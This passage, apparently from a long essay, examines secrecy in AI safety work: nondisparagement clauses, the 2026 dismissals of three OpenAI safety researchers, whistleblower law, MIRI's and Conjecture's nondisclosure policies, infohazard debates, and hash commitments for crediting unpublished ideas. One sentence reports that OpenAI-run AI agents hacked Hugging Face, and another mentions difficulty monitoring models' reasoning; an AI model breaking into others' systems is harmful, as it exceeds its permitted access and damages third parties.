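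The dispute became public in the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led work on controlling very capable AI, left the company. *OpenAI exodus* discusses their departures alongside the agreements. A former employee's silence was no longer evidence that they had nothing to criticise, because they might have signed an agreement containing the secrecy clause.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns to a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation (full letter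 in VentureBeat, *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*).

The letter's request about confidential information went much further than ending promises not to criticise the company. A company could reasonably worry that an employee would misjudge a risk or reveal details that helped competitors or attackers. The letter tried to limit these dangers by allowing public disclosure only after other routes had failed, but somebody would still have to decide when they had failed.

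DeepMind's staff raised a similar complaint more than two years later. Many had signed contracts that banned them for life from criticising Google. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that dozens of employees had joined a discussion about the clause, which some compared to George Orwell's *1984*.

The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google staff petitioned their managers to remove the clause from their contracts. Google replied that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees. It had begun to drop the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One employee argued that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate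 people".

A promise not to enforce a clause gives less protection than removing it. Suppose a former researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that Google will sue anyway, and that defending the case would cost $500,000. The expected cost is only $5,000, but someone who could not pay $500,000 might still keep quiet. Sofia Liguori, an engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's work for the Israeli government and the US military. She had been prepared to lose her job, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

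Liguori spoke out while the clause still applied to her, so it did not silence everyone. A Google executive later told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. Former employees must still protect confidential information, so a former safety researcher can call the company reckless but may not be able to publish the test results that would support the claim.

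### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may keep quiet because of their contracts or because they fear dismissal. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether that fear is justified. The company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

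Earlier that summer, AI agents run by OpenAI had hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

The three published their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story about how hard it was to monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models. They said they had followed the company's rules as those rules stood, and that some policies for the investigation were still being written while it was under way. They also described their individual cases, and gave further details on social media:

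| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies in force |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and never shared the company's intellectual property |
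| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |

OpenAI denied punishing the fired researchers for their views. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also said it had investigated thoroughly before dismissing them (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

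The memo also said that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping models' reasoning readable enough to monitor, continuing to work with outside evaluators, and setting clear rules for how staff should do so. But Noovo Info's *Licenciés par OpenAI, trois chercheurs l’appellent à ne pas créer d’IA* (2026) reports that the part of the memo that Agence France-Presse saw did not explain what the researchers had done wrong.

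On September 10, before the dismissals, Balesni posted that there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans. The next day, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) found no report that linked these posts to the dismissals. Many other employees had also criticised the pace of AI development, and by the three researchers' count, 394 people at OpenAI signed a petition that summer to slow it down.

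The public evidence does not settle which side is right. OpenAI has not described the information or shown that the researchers mishandled it. An employer may have good reason to keep such details private, particularly if they concern security, but then nobody else can check its account. The researchers' letter is detailed, but they have an interest in clearing their names. The two sides may also sincerely disagree about whether the researchers broke the company's rules.

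The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking even if OpenAI acted fairly. If a researcher speaks to METR every week and doesn't know which of Korbak's conversations caused the trouble, the safest response is to say less in every conversation, including those the company would have approved. The three researchers reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, relays the same concern, but no published survey of OpenAI's staff shows how widespread the fear is.

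### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws protect some employees who report wrongdoing or danger, whatever their contracts require, but they do not give researchers a general right to publish. In Britain, where many DeepMind staff work, the main law is the Employment Rights Act 1996. It protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety.

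The law makes it easiest to report a concern to the employer or a regulator. Workers who go to a journalist must meet stricter conditions. For instance, they must not act for personal gain, and they usually need to have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The law might protect a DeepMind researcher who had evidence that a model endangered people, but it might not protect a former colleague who wrote that Google cared too little about safety without disclosing specific information.

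California's SB 53, a law specifically for frontier AI companies, has been in force since January 2026. It prohibits large developers from silencing or punishing employees responsible for managing safety risks who report certain dangers to the authorities or to suitable people within the company. The danger must be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These employees can also report violations of SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

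These protections could help an employee who finds that a model is about to be released with a dangerous flaw. They are much less useful to someone whose managers block a paper on a less urgent problem. Suppose Hanna finishes her deception study and finds that the training method only hides the problem. The result might matter greatly in five years, but she could struggle to show that it reveals a specific danger now. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk also doesn't cover giving such a result directly to the press.

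The signatories of the 2024 letter objected that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 partly addresses this objection by protecting reports about danger as well as lawbreaking. Employees must still rely on a court or regulator to accept their reading of the facts, and that acceptance is harder to get in a field where experts disagree about which risks are real.

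### What speaking out costs and brings

Most obviously, employees who speak out risk losing their jobs, along with access to the models that made their research possible. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, described how he lost his job there, and Zvi Mowshowitz summarised his account in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. The company later dismissed him for leaking information, but he said it had told him he would have kept his job if he had not sent the memo. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not responded more than a week after the account appeared.

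Speaking out can also raise a researcher's standing. After leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay series about the arrival of very capable AI, and founded an investment fund. Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, a forecast that reached many people outside the field. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. NPR reported that his resignation drew lawmakers' attention.

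All of them had worked at famous companies, which probably made journalists and politicians more willing to listen. An independent researcher with the same opinions might have attracted little notice. The attention also gives a departing employee some reason to dramatize a warning, but this does not make the warning false or insincere. Kokotajlo, for example, risked most of his family's wealth before he could know his forecasts would find a large audience.

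Well-known cases are also a poor guide to what usually happens, because people who kept quiet, or whose warnings nobody reported, are missing from the record. About half of those who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously. Anonymity reduced their risk of retaliation, but it also prevented them from receiving public credit for the warning or using it to win another job.

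## Voluntary secrecy in safety organisations

In November 2018, MIRI announced that its research would be nondisclosed by default, meaning that results would stay internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. MIRI feared that its research could help other people build dangerous AI. It had no product to protect, whereas companies often restrict publishing to protect their products or their image.

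Under MIRI's new policy, researchers needed a reason to publish a result, usually a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first such organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the decision was useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences.

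### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to current machine learning. Nate Soares, who ran the institute, could not tell in advance whether its ideas would also help people build more capable systems. He compared two possibilities:

- The ideas might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a square room with sides between 2 and 3 metres long has an area between 4 and 9 square metres. The method shows how wrong an answer could be, but it doesn't make computers faster. Ideas of this kind would be safe to share widely.
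- They might instead resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Ideas of this kind could speed up AI in ways nobody foresaw.

It could take years to learn which comparison fitted a new idea, so Soares favoured long delays. He accepted that the danger would be smaller if existing methods were already close to human-level AI, because new theory would then come too late to help capabilities research. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if little time remained.

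Soares also expected secrecy to help people think. Some researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose possible misuse they had not yet considered. MIRI tried retreats and rooms where everyone knew that discussion would stay private, and researchers reported thinking more freely there. They also noticed how much effort they usually spent imagining how their work would look to others. Privacy therefore removed some of their concern with recognition, at least for a while.

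These reports came from people who already took the dangers of publishing seriously, and MIRI reported no measure of whether working in private produced better ideas. Researchers who worry less about misuse might benefit much less from it.

Soares's last reason was that outsiders would learn little from unfinished ideas. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those discoveries in a few equations, and most scientists could wait for the equations. But Maxwell found them by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had kept his notebooks private, he would have needed someone of Maxwell's ability in his own laboratory to find them.

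MIRI expected the policy to make recruiting harder, because fewer outsiders could try working with its staff. It also expected that other researchers would benefit less from its results and give less feedback on them. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support, and keeping secrets would take time and strain relationships. MIRI planned to put extra effort into recruiting and accepted most of the other drawbacks, because it still expected the policy to speed up its research considerably.

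### What came of the secret research

In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly for the time they thought remained. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research or moved to new experiments.

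Soares did not know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory itself. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the effects of secrecy. An attempt to find new foundations for AI would probably have failed even if the work had been public. Outside readers might have found a flaw earlier, or taken up the staff's time with objections that led nowhere.

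Secrecy made the failure less useful to other people. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that in some research areas, nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it did not work. A newcomer with a similar idea could spend a year on it without learning that MIRI had already given it up. Researchers at open organisations also leave many failures unpublished, since failures earn little credit, but they can describe them when a colleague asks. Clark had hoped that others would learn from MIRI's decision, but the decision itself made that harder.

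In a recent discussion of the organisation's fundraising, a MIRI employee gave the personal view that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". These dates are later than those of the project Soares described, so the employee may have meant another attempt or remembered the dates of the same one loosely. The employee regarded as clear successes MIRI's work on agent foundations, much of it published, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

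Both successes were public and the failure was private, but this does not show that secrecy caused the difference. MIRI was most secretive about a very speculative project. Success is also easier to recognise in work that other people have read and used.

In 2018, Soares stressed that MIRI's work was research and not outreach. But in early 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. To persuade them, MIRI had to explain its reasoning in public, so secrecy became less central to its work.

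### The effect on donations

MIRI's annual fundraisers raised $2.5 million in 2017, $947,000 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019, when the target was $1 million. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reported that several donors disagreed with the nondisclosure policy or felt unable to judge the work without more publications, but this was only one of eight possible explanations for the shortfall. Others included a fall in the value of cryptocurrency, changes to American tax law and the absence of any gift over $100,000.

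The timing also makes the policy's effect on donations unclear. A MIRI staff member said that MIRI first announced its nondisclosure policy in April 2017, and MIRI received significantly more money that year than before. The obvious explanation was a jump in cryptocurrency prices. If that jump hid an early loss of donations, the later fall in prices could make the policy look more harmful than it was.

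Large funders kept supporting MIRI. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million, more than two-thirds of the total, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000 and everyone else gave about $1.1 million. A large funder can ask for a private explanation of secret work, but someone giving $500 usually has to rely on what is public. Secrecy may therefore make an organisation more dependent on a few people's good opinion, even if its total income does not fall.

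Donors still asked about secrecy after MIRI's change of strategy. One wanted a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets, and suggested that it could at least report the working hours and general type of projects too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that people overstated the role of secrecy, and that MIRI mainly wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one and accepted that some donors would give less as a result.

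MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser was its largest ever, and its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports a further $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By then MIRI was campaigning in public and had a widely discussed book, so the fundraiser's success does not show that donors had come to accept secret research.

### Working under secrecy

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes an early period of secrecy. She recalls a rule against even asking colleagues what they were working on, because answering might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. Researchers were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. She also met opposition when she wanted to write a blog post estimating when advanced AI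 would arrive, on the grounds that discussing this openly could make it arrive sooner.

Taylor's account is contested. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, she reports that many readers thought she had left out important information, and that the first post's score fell from above 200 to 61. The criticism concerned what she said had caused her mental health problems, not the rule about asking colleagues.

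Readers disagreed about whether the rule made sense. One thought that people who understood the dangers of AI should be able to talk to each other without asking an executive first. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies also tell staff only what they need to know, because even trustworthy people make mistakes. Someone with experience as a MIRI researcher answered that the institute could have let people say they had a secret project without saying what it was. Colleagues would then have known when to stop asking, and outsiders could have learned almost nothing from it.

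A researcher whose work MIRI funded said that the nondisclosure policy had no direct effect on them and that they published the vast majority of their work. They avoided research they thought would increase risk, so they rarely had to choose between publishing a result and keeping it secret.

### Conjecture's written rules

In 2022, the alignment company Conjecture published its own policy for information that could speed up the arrival of very capable AI. The rules did not cover information that would merely embarrass the company. They put every project into one of three classes:

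| Class | Who may know |
|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals |
| Private | Members of named groups |
| Public | Anyone, though staff should use discretion |

Each secret or private project had a document listing who knew about it. Staff could say only that they were working on something secret, which is close to the alternative the MIRI researcher preferred. Conjecture's head, Connor Leahy, served as coordinator, with access to every project, and settled disputes. Anyone could ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal.

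Conjecture kept the groups small because the chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of people. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability p, and people act independently, then n people all keep them with probability pⁿ. Conjecture gave the figures for 30 people, and the same formula gives those for five:

| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 5 do | Chance that all 30 do |
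|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

For a 90% chance that nobody in a group of 30 leaks anything, each person would have to be about 99.65% reliable. The calculation is a little too pessimistic if careless people tend to work together, because leaks will then cluster in a few teams. It also counts all leaks equally, although a hint to a friend may do far less damage than a full explanation to a frontier AI company.

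A secret project could be made private only if every member and the coordinator agreed. One reader pointed out that this made the most widely known secrets the hardest to release. If each member had a 95% chance of agreeing, three members would all agree 86% of the time, but ten would only 60% of the time. Another reader worried that a busy coordinator might take weeks to approve sharing a project with someone who could help.

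Conjecture would dismiss anyone who deliberately leaked information, including its leaders, but it treated honest mistakes leniently. Between organisations, it relied mainly on reputation, because a known leaker would struggle to regain trust in such a small field. Reputation deters leaks best when people can identify the leaker, which is easier when the list of people who knew the secret is short. It is a weaker deterrent for someone leaving alignment for a capabilities job, where new colleagues may not care about the leak. It may also weaken as the field grows and people become less likely to know each other.

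Conjecture also wanted staff to be able to keep secrets without losing goodwill or standing among colleagues. Without a rule, someone who refuses to answer a question can seem distrustful or self-important. A written policy gives them an impersonal reason for refusing. The company recognised that secrecy could still be lonely, especially for staff whose friends were mostly colleagues. It considered giving people some open projects alongside their secret ones, and two employees volunteered to listen to anyone who was struggling.

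A policy like this can protect a researcher's standing inside the company but does much less for their career elsewhere. Someone who spends two years on a secret project and then applies to a university will have a two-year gap in their publications. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter. One reader asked for a public report after six months but noted that secrecy might make one difficult. There seems to be no published evaluation of how well the rules worked.

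### How much to withhold

MIRI and Conjecture left open what individual researchers should do. Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, has argued that they should share almost no ideas about AI in public. In her view, any insight can help both alignment and capabilities research, and capabilities research has far more people and money. She therefore thinks researchers should ask whether a result helps alignment more than capabilities.

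Suppose companies will build a dangerous system in eight years, but researchers will need ten to learn how to align it, leaving a gap of two years. A paper that saves alignment researchers a year and capabilities researchers three months reduces the gap to 15 months. If the paper instead saves capabilities researchers 18 months, the gap grows to two and a half years, even though alignment still advances by a year. Leake thinks most published work, including interpretability, widens the gap.

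One reader objected that good researchers cannot do their best thinking in "paranoid secrecy". Another thought Leake greatly overestimated how easily an idea could advance capabilities, because researchers already have too many ideas and ignore most of them unless they come with strong experimental evidence or the backing of someone respected. In the example, an untested idea might save capabilities researchers no time. This argument justifies discussing speculative ideas more than publishing a tested method for making training cheaper. One of Leake's critics also thought people should hesitate to release such a method.

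In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan took a middle position on publishing interpretability research. They thought no general rule would work, because projects differ in how much they advance alignment and capabilities. They suggested showing riskier results to a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk work widely. This is more practical than Leake's rule, but somebody still has to judge which results are risky, and researchers with a promising paper have a reason to judge it safe.

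Paul Christiano has defended openness about what current language models can and cannot do, even if it attracts investment. He argues, as he does in defending training from human feedback, that holding back now leads to a rush later because it leaves easy improvements as "dry tinder" (quoted in *What just happened?*). The argument could hold for a warning that helps governments prepare, if most companies already know the facts, but it is weaker for a discovery that would show companies how to improve their models.

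In *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, Thane Ruthenis proposes that if a researcher shares an idea they consider dangerous, the listener should keep it private even if the listener thinks the fear is absurd. Otherwise, people with different views of the risk would either leak each other's secrets or stop talking to each other. Ruthenis exempts anything the listener already knew or later discovers independently.

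A reader suggested treating this exception as a matter of time. If Hanna would have found an idea herself a week later, the person who told her can ask her to keep quiet for only a week. But she may not know when she would have found it. A hint could also lead her to choose the experiment that reveals the answer, and she might then believe she had discovered it independently. If she published, the person who confided in her could lose both the secret and the credit.

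### Credit for steps not taken

Researchers who follow such advice rarely gain recognition for it. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, raised this problem in August 2026 in a reply to *What just happened?*. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed why language models were poor at acting independently and how to improve them. One idea was to give models somewhere to write down intermediate thoughts, as people do on paper. The group saw that these ideas could advance capabilities, so it wrote nothing about them and kept working on its theory of agents made up of other agents.

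Kulveit said that people get "~zero credit for steps not taken". He thought that if the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous. Instead it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He added that attention creates a similar problem, since Daniel Kokotajlo won respect by leaving OpenAI on principle, but a more far-sighted Kokotajlo who had refused to join would have struggled to get noticed.

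John Wentworth agreed with the facts but thought Kulveit had lost sight of what was at stake. He believed he could earn ten times as much in capabilities research, but he cared far more about not dying. He thought having trouble with staff and funding was obviously better than publishing work that would bring human extinction closer.

Kulveit replied that most people cannot keep this up. They rarely decide to do harm for money, he said, but their beliefs gradually shift until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful. He guessed that he knew a few dozen people who could resist in a sensible way, and thought it better to change the rewards than to depend on self-sacrifice. Wentworth agreed that this was true of most people, but said he had trained himself to treat the pull of status as a trap, because it promises prestige and mostly produces conformity.

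Ngo thought that communities which gave credit for restraint would achieve more in the long run, even if they stayed small because many people could not make the sacrifice. He had praised MIRI for its nondisclosure policy. He had also praised a researcher known as Janus, who knew a way to get models to reason step by step more than a year before it became popular but did not publicise it. So restraint can bring some recognition, but usually only after other people learn about it. MIRI had announced its policy publicly, but few people could have known what Kulveit's group had discussed at its retreat.

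Outsiders can also misjudge restraint, because someone who quietly delayed a paper can easily look no different from someone who never considered it. Ngo at first contrasted the examples above with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, saying Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size. Ngo later withdrew the claim because of further evidence.

Kulveit later said the funding trouble was mostly from 2023 to 2025. His group has received more money since 2026 and is growing reasonably fast, though he still thinks restraint earns little credit. Conferences and published research are the usual ways to win support, and one reader who offered a donation had particularly enjoyed a conference the group organised, while another praised its research.

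The group's difficulties may also have had other causes, such as an abstract subject that few funders understood. It is also unclear how much good the group's silence did, since Kulveit called the ideas low-hanging, which suggests that other people were likely to find them soon. Another participant guessed that having an idea is only a small part of improving a model, so the group might not have become famous by pursuing it. Kulveit's account is good evidence that restraint can feel unrewarded, but weaker evidence of how much the group lost by it.

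Another reader pointed out that rewarding restraint would also cause problems, because anyone can claim not to have done something. The reader thought it might be easier to give people negative credit for harmful work. Negative credit would at least apply to things people had actually done, although researchers still disagree about the harm done by even well-known work, such as training from human feedback.

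### Claims that nobody can check

If a community respected people for keeping dangerous ideas private, some people would have a reason to pretend to have such ideas. Claiming to have solved a problem ordinarily invites requests for proof, but a person can refuse them and seem responsible by saying that the solution is too dangerous to share. A company could use the same excuse to protect a commercial secret.

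Saying that a breakthrough is too dangerous to reveal is little evidence that it is real. Suppose that one in 100 researchers who say they have a dangerous breakthrough really has one. Those who are right and those who are mistaken can both say that it is too dangerous to reveal, so saying it leaves the chance at 1%. Now suppose that strong published work on a similar problem is ten times as common among those with a real breakthrough as among the rest. For a researcher with such work, the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a chance of about 9%, which still leaves a good deal of doubt.

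Deliberate lying may be less common than honest mistakes. One of Leake's critics noted that researchers who are afraid to test an idea can continue to think it is better than it is. They may also overestimate how new it is, because frontier companies keep much of their own knowledge private. Colleagues who share the secret can point out errors, but they may overlook the same ones as the researchers if the organisation chose them partly because they shared its outlook.

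In one online discussion, a critic of MIRI said the institute's private research looked like "a lot of nothing from the outside". Another participant answered that Yudkowsky's public writing had shown real insight into alignment, for which funders had in effect given him tenure. The participant thought such support reasonable as long as outsiders did not also defer to opinions that rested on hidden work. On this view, a funder could pay someone to pursue a secret idea without treating their unexplained forecasts as expert advice.

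This distinction is hard to maintain, because people tend to take a generous grant as a sign that the recipient is right. The funder also has to decide when to stop paying. In December 2019, MIRI told its donors that its secret research was making steady progress, and they had no way to check. They learned that the research had largely failed only when MIRI told them a year later.

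## Ways to credit unpublished work

MIRI's donors might have found its private research easier to judge if MIRI had deposited something that outsiders could check later. Scientists have long used such deposits to claim a discovery without explaining it. These arrangements differ in what the researcher hands over, who can check it, when the researcher gets credit and how they can fail.

### Anagrams, sealed notes and delayed papers

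| Device | What the researcher hands over | Who can check it | When credit arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | The scrambled letters of a sentence | Anyone, once the author reveals the sentence | When the author explains the discovery |
| Sealed note | A full account, which an academy keeps unopened | Whoever opens it | When the academy opens it |
| Delayed paper | A finished paper, which a journal holds back | Editors and advisers at first, everyone later | Among insiders at once, in public after release |
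| Classified report | A full account inside a government agency | Colleagues with clearance | When the agency releases it, if it ever does |

An anagram could establish when someone made a claim, but not whether the claim was right. Galileo's 1610 anagram encoded a sentence reporting that Saturn was triple. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a different message, about two moons of Mars. Galileo had misinterpreted Saturn's ring, which he saw through a weak telescope. Christiaan Huygens worked out that it was a ring, published his own anagram in 1656 and explained it in 1659.

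Isaac Newton put an anagram in a 1676 letter meant for Gottfried Leibniz. It encoded one sentence about the problem his calculus could solve, so it did not show that he had a working method. Leibniz published first, and from 1699 the two men's supporters fought over who had invented calculus. Historians now believe that the two men invented it independently.

A sealed note can contain the whole method. The Royal Society in London accepted such notes in the 1660s, and the Academy of Sciences in Paris still held them in the twentieth century. In February 1940, Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Paris academy a notebook on random processes. He died that June, and the academy did not open the notebook until 2000. It anticipated important results that had since made other people famous, and it established his priority 60 years after his death.

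Journals can credit work they hold back by recording when they received it, as *Physical Review* did during the Second World War. From 1940, American journals sent papers on nuclear fission to a committee organised by the physicist Gregory Breit, which could ask authors to delay publication. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted their report on the discovery of plutonium in January 1941, and *Physical Review* printed it in 1946 with the original date. Seaborg shared a Nobel Prize in 1951. Leaders of the atomic bomb project, whose recognition mattered most to his work, had known about the discovery before it was published.

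In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

British government cryptographers fared worse than Seaborg. In 1970, James Ellis of the intelligence agency GCHQ proposed that people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods by 1974. American academics published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, and five of them later won Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. GCHQ revealed its employees' work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis had died. The British records were enough to establish who came first, but the methods were already named after the Americans.

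### How a hash commitment works

A hash commitment is the modern form of the anagram. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string.

Suppose Hanna discovers why models lose track of long tasks and decides that publishing the reason would be dangerous. She could commit to it in four steps:

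1. She writes a file that explains the idea and includes her name.
2. She adds a long random string to the file and keeps an exact copy.
3. She runs the file through the hash function and posts the result on a public site that records the date and that she cannot edit.
4. When the idea is no longer dangerous, she releases the file. Anyone can run it through the same function and compare the results.

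The random string prevents guessing. If the file contained only a short sentence, a rival could hash thousands of likely sentences and look for a match. A random string of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Someone who had guessed the sentence and could test a trillion values a second would still need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

A match proves that the file existed by the posting date. It does not prove that the idea was good or that Hanna came up with it herself, since she could have heard it from a colleague.

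A researcher could also post hashes of many explanations and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. If each of 20 explanations has an independent 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the successful explanation would greatly overrate her judgement. Requiring her to number her commitments and eventually reveal them all would expose this, unless she had posted some under other names.

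### Showing that a secret idea is good

In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, Jan Kulveit complained that restraint earns little credit. A reader suggested that researchers hash ideas that could advance capabilities, then reveal them once other people had discovered or overtaken them.

Another participant had considered this and decided against it. Proving that one had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, and the participant did not think that was worthwhile for an idea they would never pursue. The objection is strong. If Hanna writes only that models need somewhere to keep notes, readers may later say that everyone knew that. If she instead spends three months testing a design, she loses that time for publishable work and has a more dangerous file to protect.

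Google's quantum computing team found a way to answer this objection for one kind of result. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin. The estimate depended on a new circuit, the sequence of operations the computer would perform. The team kept the circuit private and published its hash with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets people verify a statement without learning the secret behind it.

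The proof showed that the team had run a public checking program on the secret circuit. The program calculated the circuit's hash, generated 9,024 test problems from the circuit's contents so that the team could not simply choose easy ones, and checked every answer. It also confirmed that the circuit was within stated size limits. If the circuit gave wrong answers more than 1% of the time, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 4 in 10⁴⁰.

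This gave the team a date and evidence of quality without revealing the method. But readers had to trust the checking program. Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits described in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) how one of its researchers had exploited bugs in that program to forge a proof that appeared to beat Google's. His circuit used almost six million of the most resource-intensive operations, and the program counted none. The bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims, and Google fixed them. The researcher could find them only because Google had published the program.

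The secret also lasted only about two months before André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits with similar costs. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, congratulated him on being the first to match them. Craig Gidney had found the original improvement about a year earlier and was a co-author of the Google paper. He explained that an earlier paper by his team, on another subject, had already revealed the main technique. He also gave three general reasons to expect such secrets to fail:

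- Announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find.
- The announcement tells criminals or hostile governments whom to threaten for the details.

Gidney concluded that researchers should publish openly, but the arrangement assigned credit fairly well. Google's team kept its claim to be first, and Schrottenloher received credit for a circuit that others could study. Trail of Bits thinks that papers with clear methods usually have the most influence, so more researchers may cite Schrottenloher's over time.

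Few alignment results would suit a proof of this kind. To prove that her idea helps with long tasks, Hanna would have to run a language model inside a system where even ordinary computations take a lot of computing power. Nobody knows what the checking program should test to verify a claim that a training method removes deception.

Sometimes a researcher can instead prove that they have a secret method by meeting a challenge. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia showed that he could solve cubic equations by answering 30 problems set by a rival, without explaining how. Some modern results could be proved this way too. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

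The cryptographer Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can check that it forges signatures. A researcher who wanted to keep the code secret could demonstrate the attack by forging signatures for keys a referee chose. The AES result is harder to verify because it only makes an attack somewhat faster. A computer can check a formal proof of the speed-up, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

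### Credit within a trusted circle

When no program or challenge can test an idea, a researcher can show it to a few people qualified to judge it. They can give credit immediately, for example by offering a job or writing a reference. Hanna's supervisor could tell an employer that her private work was as good as a strong conference paper, but the employer would have to trust the supervisor's judgement.

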